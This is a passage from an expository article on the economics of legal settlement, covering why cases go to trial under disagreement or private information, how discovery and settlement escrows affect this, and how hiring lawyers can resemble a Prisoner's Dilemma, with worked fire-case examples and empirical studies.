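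If win rates reveal nothing about the law, no one can use them to judge whether it favors plaintiffs. If courts became stricter with electricians and lowered the standard from 50 to 45, the parties would settle by the new standard, and the close cases would be those near 45. With very accurate estimates, plaintiffs would still win about half their trials. But in the example above, with a standard deviation of ten points, their win rate would rise from 65% to 68%, and with a standard deviation of two points it would rise by less than one percentage point.

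How much we can learn from a win rate therefore depends on how accurately real litigants judge their cases. Priest and Klein thought litigants were extremely accurate, because only about 1% of American cases reached trial and Priest and Klein assumed the other 99% settled. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, since judges end many cases without a trial, and note that the rate is often 20% or lower in other countries. If so, real litigants are far from the limiting case of perfect accuracy.

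Priest and Klein were also wrong about costs. They estimated that settling saves about a third of the stakes, because American plaintiffs' lawyers commonly charge a third of whatever the client recovers. But under a simple contract of this kind, the client pays the same share after a settlement as after a trial, so settling saves nothing on the fee. The estimate also leaves out the defendant's costs.

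Researchers have tested the 50% figure against court records in many ways, but the finding that tried cases differ from settled ones has held up much better. In *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, for example, Chang and Hubbard (2018) found support for this finding in Taiwan.

### Deals that the rule takes for granted

Priest and Klein, like Landes, Posner and Gould before them, assumed that the parties go to trial if no settlement range exists and settle whenever one does. The claim that they go to trial without a range is hard to dispute, because any payment would leave at least one side worse off than it expects to be at trial. The claim that they always settle when a range exists needs an argument, because in the Game of Chicken two hard bargainers go to trial even though both know that there is a range.

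The early writers knew about this gap. Landes mentions that bargaining costs could prevent a deal but assumes they don't. Posner writes that a settlement range is "not a sufficient condition" for settlement, but expects talks to fail only rarely when one exists, except perhaps when many parties each hold out for a larger share.

Lee and Klerman's defense of the assumption depends on what kind of disagreement the parties have. If they hold different opinions and each knows what the other thinks, neither has private information, and standard bargaining theory predicts that they will settle whenever there is a deal they both prefer to a trial.

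The assumption is harder to defend if each side's reading is private. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that in many situations, no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money. Lee and Klerman reply that the theorem covers people whose valuations are unrelated, whereas two litigants are reading the same facts. In a 1992 paper, Preston McAfee and Philip Reny found that a suitable procedure exists when valuations are related, although it may need a third party who covers any shortfall and breaks even on average. Real litigants have no such third party, so this result shows that the assumption is consistent but not that it describes how people settle.

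The 50% prediction can hold even without perfect bargaining. Klerman, Lee and Liu replaced perfect bargaining with specific procedures, such as a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Under some reasonable conditions, plaintiffs' win rate still approached 50% as the parties' estimates became more accurate.

However, which cases reach trial can depend on how the sides bargain. In Friedman and Wittman's model, the plaintiff names a demand and the defendant names an offer at the same time. Close cases are then more likely to go to trial, as in Priest and Klein's model, if trials are expensive. If trials are cheap, close cases are more likely to settle and extreme ones to be tried.

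Court records may not show which account of bargaining is right. Gelbach (2016) proves that a generalized version of Priest and Klein's model can reproduce the pattern of beliefs, trials and verdicts from any other model of litigation, including models in which the parties sometimes fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to a trial.

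## Private information: one side knows what the case is worth

In models of private information, one side knows something the other doesn't. The electrician may remember skipping a safety check, for instance, or only the shop owner may know how much stock burned. The two sides would agree if they knew the same facts, whereas in the coin-toss model they could still rate the odds differently. Most theoretical work on settlement since the 1980s has used private information to explain trials.

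The informed side can't solve the problem just by saying what it knows. A careless electrician would claim to have been careful, just as a careful one would, so the plaintiff has no reason to believe the claim. Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Economic Theories of Settlement Bargaining*, say that trials in these models come from "rational wariness" rather than the "intransigence" of the older theory.

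### One demand to an informed defendant

*Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) showed how unequal information can prevent a settlement. In the model, the uninformed side makes one final offer, and the informed side either accepts it or goes to trial. Economists call this a screening model because the offer separates informed parties who accept from those who refuse.

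Suppose the electrician knows the plaintiff's chance of winning, while the plaintiff knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 20% to 80%. The stakes are still $100,000 and a trial still costs each side $15,000. If the chance is 30%, the electrician expects a trial to cost $45,000 ($30,000 in damages and $15,000 in legal costs) and so accepts any demand up to that amount. The plaintiff can work out this limit for each possible chance of winning and choose the demand that brings in the most on average.

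| Plaintiff's demand | Defendants who accept | Share of cases that settle | Plaintiff's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | All | 100% | $35,000 |
| $50,000 | Those facing a chance of 35% or more | 75% | $40,625 |
| $65,000 | Those facing a chance of 50% or more | 50% | $42,500 |
| $80,000 | Those facing a chance of 65% or more | 25% | $40,625 |
| $95,000 | Almost none | 0% | $35,000 |

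The best demand is $65,000. Half of all defendants refuse it and go to trial. The plaintiff's chance of winning those cases ranges from 20% to 50%, so plaintiffs win 35% of them.

An example with 60 defendants, one for each percentage point between a 20% and an 80% chance of losing at trial, shows why $65,000 is the best demand. About 30 of them accept it. If the plaintiff asks for $1,000 more, those who still accept pay roughly $30,000 more in total, but one defendant, with a 50% chance of losing, now refuses. The plaintiff gets $35,000 on average from that trial instead of a $65,000 settlement, and this $30,000 loss cancels the gain. More than 30 defendants would pay the extra $1,000 if the demand were lower, and fewer would if it were higher, so the plaintiff would gain by moving the demand toward $65,000 in either case.

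### How costs and stakes change the trial rate

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *a* and *b* be the lowest and highest possible chances of winning, and let *m* be the chance at which a defendant is indifferent between paying and going to trial. The plaintiff's demand is best when

(*b* − *m*)*J* = *c*<sub>P</sub> + *c*<sub>D</sub>.

The left side is the gain from defendants who would still pay a slightly higher demand, and the right side is the surplus lost with each one who would not. It follows that

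- the best demand is *bJ* − *c*<sub>P</sub>;
- the share of cases that go to trial is 1 − (*c*<sub>P</sub> + *c*<sub>D</sub>)/((*b* − *a*)*J*).

In the fire case, (*b* − *a*)*J* is $60,000, the difference between the highest and lowest average judgment. The two sides would save $30,000 by settling, which is half of that, so half of the cases go to trial. If the savings were $60,000 or more, the plaintiff would make a demand that every defendant accepts.

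| Change to the fire case | Plaintiff's best demand | Share of cases tried |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $65,000 | 50% |
| A trial costs each side $5,000 | $75,000 | 83% |
| A trial costs each side $25,000 | $55,000 | 17% |
| The claim is for $200,000 | $145,000 | 75% |
| The chance lies between 35% and 65% | $50,000 | 0% |

Cheaper trials and higher stakes both lead to more trials, as they do when the two sides disagree about the odds. The threshold is also similar. Trials occur here if the plaintiff's range of uncertainty is wider than 30 points, while two optimists go to trial if their estimates differ by more than 30 points.

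Only the total cost affects the trial rate. If a trial cost the plaintiff $5,000 and the defendant $25,000, the plaintiff would demand $75,000, but half of all defendants would still refuse. (A rule that makes the loser pay both sides' costs is different, because it ties those costs to the result.)

The formula assumes that every chance between *a* and *b* is equally likely. More generally, let *F*(*m*) be the share of defendants who face a chance below *m*, and *f*(*m*) the density of defendants at *m*. The condition is then (1 − *F*(*m*))*J* = *f*(*m*)(*c*<sub>P</sub> + *c*<sub>D</sub>). A plaintiff asks for less if many defendants are close to refusing.

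### Why unequal knowledge is worse than shared ignorance

Trials happen in this model because the electrician knows more than the plaintiff, not just because the plaintiff is uncertain. If the electrician knew no more than the plaintiff, both would put the chance at 50%, the plaintiff would again demand $65,000, and the electrician would always accept.

When only the electrician knows the odds, the same demand brings the plaintiff $42,500 on average, or $22,500 less. Trials account for $15,000 of the loss, because they waste $30,000 in half of all cases. Defendants gain the other $7,500. An electrician with an 80% chance of losing would pay up to $95,000 to avoid a trial but settles for $65,000. One with a 20% chance goes to trial and gains nothing, because the trial costs $35,000 on average, the same amount a fully informed plaintiff would have demanded.

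Two uninformed sides may therefore prefer to stay uninformed. In a 1993 model by Daughety and Reinganum, either side can pay an expert to find out what the case is worth. If neither side knows at the start, neither buys the information, because they never go to trial while both are uninformed but would sometimes do so if only one knew.

### When the informed side makes the offer

Reinganum and Wilde, in *Settlement and Litigation Under Alternative Legal Systems*, let the informed side make the offer. The plaintiff knows the true damages and makes one demand, while the defendant knows only how likely each amount is. Economists call this a signaling model because the demand can reveal what the plaintiff knows. The version they published in 1986 and Bebchuk's model became the two standard models of settlement.

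Suppose both sides in the fire case agree that the plaintiff has an even chance of winning, but only the plaintiff knows whether the fire did $40,000 or $160,000 of damage. The average judgment is $20,000 for the smaller loss and $80,000 for the larger. A defendant who knew the damages would pay up to $35,000 to settle the smaller claim and up to $95,000 to settle the larger.

If the defendant always agreed to pay $95,000, every plaintiff would demand it. So in equilibrium the defendant refuses that demand with probability *r*, which is just high enough to make exaggeration unprofitable.

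- A plaintiff with small damages gets $35,000 by asking for $35,000. Asking for $95,000 brings $95,000 if the defendant pays and $5,000 if the case goes to trial, for an average of $95,000 − $90,000*r*.
- A plaintiff with large damages who asks for $95,000 gets $95,000 or, after a trial, $65,000, for an average of $95,000 − $30,000*r*.

The first plaintiff gains nothing by exaggerating if *r* is at least 2/3. At that rate the second plaintiff still averages $75,000, much more than the $35,000 from a low demand. Each plaintiff therefore makes an honest demand, and the defendant can tell the damages from it. The defendant refuses two-thirds of the high demands even though they are honest. A trial over large damages would cost the defendant $95,000 on average, the same as accepting the demand, and if the defendant accepted every high demand, the first plaintiff would exaggerate.

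When the damages can be any amount in between, the defendant's chance of refusing rises smoothly with the demand. Each plaintiff asks for the average judgment plus the defendant's trial costs, and the defendant refuses a demand of *S* with probability

*r*(*S*) = 1 − e<sup>−(*S* − *S*<sub>L</sub>)/(*c*<sub>P</sub> + *c*<sub>D</sub>)</sup>,

where *S*<sub>L</sub> is the lowest demand that any plaintiff makes.

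| True damages | Plaintiff's demand | Chance that the defendant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $35,000 | 0% |
| $70,000 | $50,000 | 39% |
| $100,000 | $65,000 | 63% |
| $130,000 | $80,000 | 78% |
| $160,000 | $95,000 | 86% |

If every amount is equally likely, about 57% of cases go to trial. In the screening model, a cutoff separates the cases that settle from those that go to trial. In the signaling model, almost any case can go to trial, but plaintiffs with the largest losses go most often.

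Having private information helps the electrician in the screening model but hurts the plaintiff here. Daughety and Reinganum (2014), in *Settlement and Trial*, point out that the plaintiff would do better if the defendant knew the damages. In the two-amount example, a plaintiff with large damages would then get $95,000 instead of an average of $75,000.

Besides the equilibrium with honest demands, Reinganum and Wilde find others in which plaintiffs with different damages all make the same demand. Theorists usually rule these out with stricter assumptions about what the defendant would infer from an unexpected demand, so the prediction of honest demands depends partly on those assumptions.

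Both standard models also assume that the court discovers the truth. Daughety and Reinganum call this an "omniscient" court and note that models in which the court can make mistakes are rarer.

### When both sides know something

In *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018) call it "extreme and unrealistic" to assume that one side knows everything relevant and the other knows only the general odds. They give the example of a dismissed employee who sues for discrimination. The employee may know more about how a supervisor behaved, while the employer may know more about how the employee's work compared with coworkers' work.

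In a 1989 model by Urs Schweizer, each side receives either good or bad news about the case. In a 1994 model by Daughety and Reinganum, the plaintiff knows the damages and the defendant knows the chance of liability. According to Daughety and Reinganum, the two models combine signaling and screening in the same way. The side making the offer reveals its own information through the amount, and the offer separates opponents who would accept it from those who would refuse.

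Friedman and Wittman treat the two sides alike, since both name a figure at the same time and they settle halfway if the offer covers the demand. Suppose each side in the fire case has a private estimate of the judgment, equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000, and the court will award the average of the two estimates. If a trial costs each side $15,000, then in equilibrium

- the plaintiff demands two-thirds of its estimate plus $20,000;
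- the defendant offers two-thirds of its estimate plus about $13,300.

Both figures have limits at the extremes, but these don't change which cases settle. If both sides estimate $50,000, the plaintiff demands about $53,300 and the defendant offers about $46,700, so they go to trial even though settling would save them a combined $30,000. Cases settle only if the defendant's estimate is at least $10,000 higher than the plaintiff's, so about 60% go to trial. If a trial cost each side $25,000, that share would fall to about 13%, and at $33,333 or more every case would settle.

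Each side asks for a little more than it needs because it can't see how much the other would give. It also has to consider what a deal would reveal about the other side's estimate of the case's value. If the defendant's offer meets the plaintiff's demand, the defendant's estimate was probably high, so the plaintiff might have won more in court. Friedman and Wittman compare this to an auction, where the winner has to allow for the chance that the other bidders had reason to bid less.

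In practice, the two sides' information usually overlaps. The employer can question the supervisor, and the employee has some idea of how the work compared. Klerman and colleagues therefore model each side's information as an imperfect reading of the same facts, as Priest and Klein do, and let one side make a final offer. When the plaintiff makes the offer, plaintiffs with weak readings all demand the same low amount, which every defendant accepts. Plaintiffs with stronger readings demand much more, and the defendant can infer from the amount how strong their reading is. As in Priest and Klein's model, most cases that reach trial are close.

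### Whether it matters who makes the offer

Friedman and Wittman complain that the standard models give very different results depending on which side makes the offer. The fire case shows this. Suppose again that the electrician knows the plaintiff's chance of winning, which lies between 20% and 80%, but now the electrician makes the final offer.

| | Plaintiff makes the offer | Electrician makes the offer |
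|---|---|---|
| Share of cases tried | 50% | 57% |
| Plaintiff's average result | $42,500 | $35,000 |
| Electrician's average cost | $57,500 | $52,000 |

Even the direction of the change depends on the details. If the chance could only be 20% or 80%, the share of cases tried would fall from 50% to 33% when the electrician made the offer. When both sides have private information, Klerman and colleagues find that the side making the offer tends to win most trials, because it settles nearly all the cases it would probably lose.

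Daughety and Reinganum reply that the two standard models still agree on a good deal. In both, higher trial costs lead to more settlements, and a wider range of possible judgments leads to fewer. In another part of their 1993 model, each side can make a proposal or wait for the other's. Both propose immediately, and a fixed rule combines the proposals into a compromise. The payoffs are the same as in one of the standard models, but which one depends on that rule and on which side is informed. The models are therefore a better guide to whether a change would make trials more or less common than to how common trials would be.

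### Whether one final offer is realistic

In the screening model, a defendant who refuses $65,000 reveals that the plaintiff's chance of winning is below 50%. If there were still time before trial, the plaintiff would do best to demand $35,000 next, which every remaining defendant would accept. But a defendant who expected this would refuse the first demand, even with a weak defense. So the plaintiff can get $65,000 only if the first demand is final.

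In Kathryn Spier's 1992 model, the plaintiff can make a series of demands before a fixed trial date. If negotiating is free, all the bargaining takes place in the last round, so the model with one final offer gives the same result. If each round costs the plaintiff something, many cases settle in the first round and many in the last, with few in between.

There is some evidence for a rush of settlements at the end. Fournier and Zuehlke found Spier's predictions consistent with a survey of federal lawsuits from 1979 to 1981. Deffains and Doriat studied two French jurisdictions and found the pattern for some types of case but not others. But late settlements have other possible explanations, such as the Game of Chicken, in which the parties lose little by waiting.

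The argument depends on a firm deadline. Daughety and Reinganum consider one plausible because defendants gain from delay, so courts must set trial dates. Without a deadline, the theory gives less definite answers. In a version of Spier's model where the plaintiff can choose when to go to court, the possible outcomes range from no waste to a trial in every case. But in a model by Wang, Kim and Yi, the two sides can alternate offers indefinitely, and the result is still the same as when an uninformed defendant makes a single offer.

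### Why discovery doesn't remove the problem

If private information causes trials, compulsory discovery ought to prevent them. Even without compulsion, an electrician with a strong defense has a reason to prove that it is strong. In a 1989 model by Shavell, informed parties can prove what they know at no cost. Those with strong cases do so, and the other side concludes that anyone who stays silent has a weak case. As a result, every dispute settles.

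Some cases still go to trial if some people can't prove what they know, perhaps because a fire destroyed their records. Their opponents can't tell them apart from people with something to hide, so they make both groups the same low offer, and those with strong cases refuse it. Compulsory disclosure reduces the number of these trials but doesn't eliminate them.

Proof also costs money, and which side would pay for it depends on which side makes the final offer. Daughety and Reinganum describe a 2005 model by Farmer and Pecorino that analyzes a final offer from either side.

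- In the screening model, no informed party would pay to disclose. An electrician with a strong defense would have to pay as much to settle as to go to trial, and one with a weak defense would lose an advantage. But the uninformed plaintiff would pay up to $22,500 for discovery that revealed the true odds.
- In the signaling model, the uninformed defendant would pay nothing for discovery, because the plaintiff's demand already takes everything the defendant would pay to avoid a trial. But a plaintiff with $160,000 in damages would pay up to $20,000 to prove them in the two-amount example.

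In Sobel's model of discovery, both sides have private information, but only the defendant has to disclose it. Compulsory discovery always makes a trial less likely, and it makes the plaintiff better off and the defendant worse off.

Some information stays hidden even after thorough discovery. Friedman and Wittman mention the arguments a lawyer plans to make to the jury, the questions prepared for the other side's witnesses, and what a party knows about the judge's biases. A plaintiff who told the defendant that the judge favored plaintiffs would only prompt the defendant to ask for a different judge.

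Even a little hidden information can cause a trial, because discovery also uses up money that a settlement could have saved. Suppose discovery in the fire case narrows the plaintiff's chance of winning to between 40% and 60%, but uses up $10,000 of each side's $15,000 in costs. The range of average judgments shrinks from $60,000 to $20,000, and the remaining joint costs from $30,000 to $10,000. The plaintiff now demands $55,000, and half of all defendants still refuse. Discovery prevents trials only if it reduces uncertainty by a larger proportion than it reduces the remaining costs.

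Private information can also explain why the parties don't settle before discovery. In a model by Schwartz and Wickelgren, the defendant makes a low early offer, and plaintiffs with small damages accept it. The others refuse, go through discovery and then settle. The defendant's threat to use discovery is credible only if enough plaintiffs with unknown damages remain to make discovery worth its cost, which limits how many cases can settle early.

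In Schrag's 1999 model, each side uses discovery to find new evidence for its own case. A careless defendant avoids any early offer that would reveal the carelessness, because the plaintiff would then search harder. Early settlement becomes more likely if a judge limits the plaintiff's discovery and less likely if the judge limits the defendant's.

### Settling without revealing anything

Robert Gertner and Geoffrey Miller proposed a different remedy in 1995, called a settlement escrow. The plaintiff submits a demand to a neutral third party, and the defendant submits an offer. If the offer is higher than the demand, the third party imposes a settlement halfway between them. If not, the third party reports only that there was no overlap.

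Suppose the plaintiff would accept $40,000. If the plaintiff said so in ordinary bargaining, the defendant might suspect that the case is weak and offer less. With an escrow, the defendant learns this only after the settlement is binding, so the plaintiff has less reason to exaggerate.

Babcock and Landeo tested the idea in a 2004 laboratory experiment in which only the plaintiff knew the damages. With an escrow, participants settled more often, sooner, and for amounts closer to the true damages. The result supports the theory that fear of revealing information hinders settlement, although an experiment leaves out most of the cost and complexity of a lawsuit.

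Evidence from real disputes is harder to get because researchers rarely know what each side knew. A 1991 study by Henry Farber and Michelle White, which used data from a hospital, is an exception. According to Daughety (1997), an earlier version of the survey *Settlement*, the study found that apparent differences in information affected how often and how quickly cases settled.

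## Whether lawyers raise or lower the cost of a dispute

The models so far treat a lawsuit as a contest between two parties who act for themselves. In practice, lawyers do most of the work, and they may raise or lower the cost of a dispute. One theory is that hiring a lawyer is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side pays for one because the other might. A rival theory is that lawyers with a reputation for cooperating can help their clients escape the dilemma in discovery.

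### Hiring a lawyer as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested the first theory on pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions. From 1978 to 1995, these disputes went to final-offer arbitration by default. Each side, with or without a lawyer, proposed a percentage raise, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals.

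Let *a* be the amount by which a lawyer shifts the average award in the client's favor, and *x* the lawyer's fee, both as a percentage of the wage bill. The table shows how each side fares compared with a dispute in which neither has a lawyer, with the employer's result first.

| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer has no lawyer** | 0, 0 | −*a*, *a* − *x* |
| **Employer has a lawyer** | *a* − *x*, −*a* | −*x*, −*x* |

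Suppose a lawyer shifts the award by 2% of the wage bill in the client's favor and costs 0.5%. A side that hires one gains 1.5% if the other side has none. If the other side has one, hiring reduces the loss from 2% to 0.5%. Hiring is therefore the dominant strategy, as it is whenever the shift in the award, *a*, is greater than the fee, *x*. Both sides hire, the lawyers' effects on the award cancel out, and each side is worse off by its fee than if neither had hired.

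The records show which proposal won, but not what raise the arbitrator thought was right. To estimate *a*, Ashenfelter and colleagues assumed that arbitrators choose the proposal closest to their own figure. If the employer offers 4% and the union asks for 6%, the employer wins when the arbitrator's figure is below 5%. A lawyer who shifts that figure changes the chance of winning, so the researchers could estimate the size of the shift from the win rates.

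### What lawyers were worth in New Jersey

In the 814 cases with information about lawyers, employers won 41% when neither side had a lawyer and 45% when both did. They won 71% when only the employer had a lawyer and 19% when only the union did. The difference between 41% and 45% could be due to chance.

These figures could mislead if sides with lawyers also made more moderate proposals. Ashenfelter and colleagues therefore took the proposals into account in the 620 cases where they were recorded. A lawyer still raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. A lawyer for the union shifted the arbitrator's figure up by 2.1 points, and a lawyer for the employer shifted it down by 2.5.

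A lawyer usually cost a union about $5,000 and an employer up to $15,000. A permanent raise of 1% was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per police officer, so Ashenfelter and colleagues conclude that a lawyer would pay off for either side in a bargaining unit of five to ten employees. This estimate may be slightly low for employers, because a lawyer can only change which of the two proposals wins. If the proposals are two percentage points apart, raising the chance of winning by 25 percentage points is worth half a percent of wages, or $1,000 to $1,500 per officer. A union would then recover its fee with five officers at most, but an employer paying $15,000 might need 10 to 15. Most police departments, except very small ones, would still have found a lawyer worthwhile.

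Lawyers became more common as the system aged. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% of cases from 1990 to 1995. By the end, each side used a lawyer about 90% of the time. Employers started using lawyers later than unions did and seem to have learned from experience. They hired lawyers in 57% of their first arbitrations, but in 68% once they had been through at least four. They may have been slow to see the danger of going without a lawyer, or may have avoided hiring one in the hope that unions would do the same.

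Lawyers may have helped at first by talking employers out of unrealistic offers. From 1978 to 1983, the two proposals were about 0.6 points closer together when the employer had a lawyer. The effect disappeared after 1983, and union lawyers never had a measurable effect of this kind.

### Other disputes with the same pattern

Ashenfelter and colleagues found similar patterns in three earlier studies by other researchers. The studies covered 755 arbitrations over dismissed workers, civil claims that a Pittsburgh court sent to arbitration, and child custody in two California counties. In the table, "this side" is the party named in the first column.

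| Outcome | Neither has a lawyer | Only this side | Only the other side | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay disputes won by the employer | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Dismissal cases won by the union | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Share of the claim awarded to the plaintiff, Pittsburgh | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| Custody awarded to the mother | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

The Pittsburgh figures are the closest to an ordinary lawsuit, but they don't quite describe a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the plaintiff claims $100,000 and would pay a lawyer a third of the award. If the defendant has no lawyer, the plaintiff keeps about $55,000 with a lawyer and $60,000 without one. If the defendant has a lawyer, the plaintiff keeps about $43,000 with a lawyer and only $24,000 without one. The plaintiff therefore does better with a lawyer only if the defendant has one, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma hiring a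 lawyer would be better either way.

The result can still be as wasteful as in the dilemma, even when only one side has a dominant strategy. If the defendant's lawyer costs $15,000, hiring one cuts the defendant's total cost from $60,000 to $39,000 when the plaintiff has no lawyer, and from $82,000 to $80,000 when the plaintiff has one. The defendant hires a lawyer in either case, so the plaintiff does too. The plaintiff ends up with $43,000 instead of $60,000, and the defendant pays $80,000 instead of $60,000.

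The custody figures are the hardest to interpret. Nearly all the mothers wanted custody, but many fathers may not have. A father who hired a lawyer may have been more likely to win custody simply because he was trying to get it.

### Whether lawyers win cases or choose winners

Lawyers can also appear effective because they turn down weak cases. Suppose half of all claimants have an 80% chance of winning and the other half have a 20% chance, whether or not they have a lawyer. If lawyers take all the strong cases and none of the weak ones, their clients will win four times as often as everyone else, even though the lawyers have not affected any outcome. Ashenfelter and colleagues accept that this kind of selection could bias their results. They consider it less of a problem in pay disputes than in disputes about past events, because in a pay dispute a lawyer can strengthen a case by persuading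 the client to make a more reasonable proposal.

Researchers can avoid the problem by holding a lottery for free legal help, but the results of such trials conflict. In a trial in New York in the 1990s, tenants who were offered lawyers did significantly better in court. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) found that an offer of help from a Harvard legal clinic had no statistically significant effect on whether claimants in Massachusetts won appeals over unemployment benefits. Two later trials with Massachusetts tenants compared full representation with more limited legal help. One found a large benefit from full representation and the other found none. J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, suggests that the lawyers in the second trial may have made no difference because they avoided confrontation.

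A larger trial in Memphis may explain some of the disagreement. Caspi and Rafkin (2024), in *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, offered free lawyers to 307 tenants facing eviction and compared them with 833 who received no offer. Having a lawyer reduced the chance of an eviction judgment within 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61%. For the first part of the trial, tenants could also apply to a public fund that paid overdue rent. After the fund closed, the estimated effect of a lawyer fell to 8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lawyers could still delay an eviction, but Tennessee law gave them few ways to prevent one.

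Rafkin said in a 2026 Proof Over Precedent interview, *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases*, that the availability of rent money accounts for perhaps a little over half of the variation among eviction studies. This evidence is weaker than the trial's, because the lottery decided who was offered a lawyer but not who could get rent money.

The Memphis results cover only part of the payoff matrix. In the surrounding county, 91% of landlords and 5% of tenants had lawyers, so the trial mostly measured what happens when the second side also hires one. In New Jersey, hiring a lawyer when the other side already had one raised the employer's win rate from 19% to 45%. Neither Memphis result shows whether landlords and tenants would do as well if neither side had a lawyer.

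The trial also raises doubt about how much of the spending is wasteful. When a lawyer obtained money from the fund, the landlord was paid and the tenant could stay, so both sides gained. After the fund closed, the average tenant would still have wanted about $691 in cash to give up a lawyer, at least twice what the lawyer cost. When Caspi and Rafkin asked why, 63% of tenants said that a lawyer reduces stress, so the fee isn't wasted even if it doesn't change the result.

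But free lawyers may lead to higher rents for tenants in the long run. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) found that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years of New York City introducing free lawyers for tenants facing eviction.

### Choosing a lawyer as a promise to cooperate

The second theory comes from Gilson and Mnookin. In their discovery game, Able and Baker both hide evidence and keep $35 each, when they could have kept $50 each by disclosing it. Gilson and Mnookin add an earlier stage in which each party hires either a lawyer known to cooperate or a "gladiator", who will always fight. It has three rules:

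- Each party reveals its choice of lawyer before the dispute begins.
- A party that chose a cooperative lawyer and faces a gladiator can switch at no cost.
- Nobody can change lawyers after that.

Able now risks nothing by choosing a cooperative lawyer. If Baker does the same, each keeps $50. If Baker hires a gladiator, Able switches to one and keeps $35, the same as if Able had started with one. Baker can no longer get $70 by exploiting Able, so both do best to choose cooperative lawyers.

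Gilson and Mnookin think real lawsuits come close to these rules. A plaintiff's lawyer signs the complaint and a defendant's lawyer signs the reply, so each side soon knows whom the other has hired. Switching lawyers is cheap at that point but becomes expensive later, because the client must pay the new lawyer to learn the case.

The result depends on how much it costs to switch lawyers early. If switching costs $5, Able ends up with $30 after starting with a cooperative lawyer, meeting a gladiator and switching. Choosing a cooperative lawyer is then worthwhile only if Baker is at least 25% likely to do the same. If switching costs $15, Baker must be at least 50% likely to do so. If it costs more than $20, Able would rather keep the cooperative lawyer and end up with $15, so Baker can exploit Able and the original dilemma returns.

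The lawyer's reputation must also be worth protecting. Clients should be willing to pay extra for a lawyer who can save them the cost of a fight, and a lawyer known for cooperating would lose that extra income by failing to cooperate. An opposing lawyer who notices the failure can warn others without having to prove it in court. Johnston and Waldfogel (2002), in *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?*, note that very few pairs of litigants meet often in court, while lawyers face each other frequently. Lawyers therefore have a future relationship to protect even when their clients don't.

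### An experiment with law students

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested this idea on 86 Harvard law students, who played for real money. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. One agent always cooperated, another never did, and a third followed whatever mixture of moves the student specified in advance. If both students chose cooperative agents, each earned $5. If both chose uncooperative agents, each earned $3. If one chose a cooperative agent and the other an uncooperative one, they earned $1 and $7 respectively.

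Of the 40 students who played without the extra stage, 17.5% chose the cooperative agent. Of the 46 who knew they could switch if their opponent chose a different kind of agent, 76.1% chose the cooperative agent. Nine of those who did met an opponent who had not, and all nine switched.

Croson and Mnookin also report that cooperative moves rose from 39% to 80%. The 80% must be based on the moves students planned before anyone switched, because the final choices included too few cooperative moves to reach it. After the nine switches, about 64% of moves were cooperative, which is still a large increase, and 26 of the 46 students ended up in pairs where both agents always cooperated.

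Theory alone doesn't guarantee this outcome. If each student expects the other to choose an uncooperative agent, neither gains by choosing differently, so both choosing uncooperative agents is also an equilibrium. The switching rule can even reduce cooperation if it doesn't lead enough people to start with a cooperative agent, because those who do will switch if they meet an uncooperative one.

The experiment provides good evidence that people will choose a cooperative representative when it is safe to do so. It made that choice safe by using agents that followed fixed rules known to everyone and earned nothing from a longer fight. It did not test whether real lawyers can offer the same assurance.

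### When lawyers' interests differ from their clients'

Real lawyers have their own interests, which can undermine cooperation in two opposite ways. Two lawyers who charge by the hour may both gain from a long fight, and their clients may not realize that both are prolonging the case, because each client relies on their own lawyer to notice when the other is being difficult. An important client can also press a cooperative lawyer to fight dirty. A lawyer who depends on that client for most of their income may decide that keeping the client matters more than keeping a reputation for cooperating.

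The choice of lawyer also creates a conflict of interest, as Thomas Schelling pointed out to Gilson and Mnookin. A client may have to ask their cooperative lawyer whether the other side has hired a combative one, or "gladiator". The lawyer would lose the client's business by honestly answering "yes", and so has a reason to say "no".

A large law firm can reduce some of these problems. It has a bigger reputation to lose and more reason to watch its lawyers, and it rarely depends on one client. But many firms divide profits according to how much each lawyer bills, so a client who provides a tiny share of the firm's income may provide a large share of one partner's. Junior lawyers who need to bill many hours to become partners also have a reason to start arguments over discovery.

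### Reputations in family and commercial practice

Gilson and Mnookin found the clearest signs of a market for cooperative lawyers in divorce. Mnookin talked to 20 family lawyers in California, and five members of a professional association of divorce specialists gave longer interviews. They knew one another and largely agreed on who was cooperative and who was a gladiator. When cooperative lawyers faced each other, they exchanged documents informally and seldom used formal discovery. Several said they turned away clients who wanted a fight.

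These interviews support the claim that lawyers have reputations and that clients use those reputations to choose a lawyer. They are weaker evidence that cooperative lawyers make a divorce cheaper, because couples who want a peaceful divorce tend to choose such lawyers in the first place. The same selection problem affects the studies of whether lawyers help win cases. Gilson and Mnookin call their small, informal survey only suggestive.

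Large commercial cases seemed to be moving in the other direction. In the late 1950s, only 38 American law firms had more than 50 lawyers, but by 1985 there were 508. In a larger profession, lawyers are less likely to meet the same opponent again, so they take longer to build a good reputation and can more easily escape a bad one. Consistent with this, a study of discovery in Chicago found that lawyers who regularly worked in the same field and knew one another were less likely to harass or stall each other than lawyers who faced a stranger.

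Commercial lawyers' behavior is also harder to judge. Some companies sue to delay a takeover or to scare investors away from a new competitor, and have nothing to gain from cooperation. A lawyer who fights hard for such a client may cooperate in other cases, but opponents can't easily tell. Most commercial lawyers say they cooperate until the other side stops, which is the tit-for-tat strategy. In a computer tournament where players sometimes misread each other's moves, tit for tat finished eighth out of 13, and a more forgiving strategy won.

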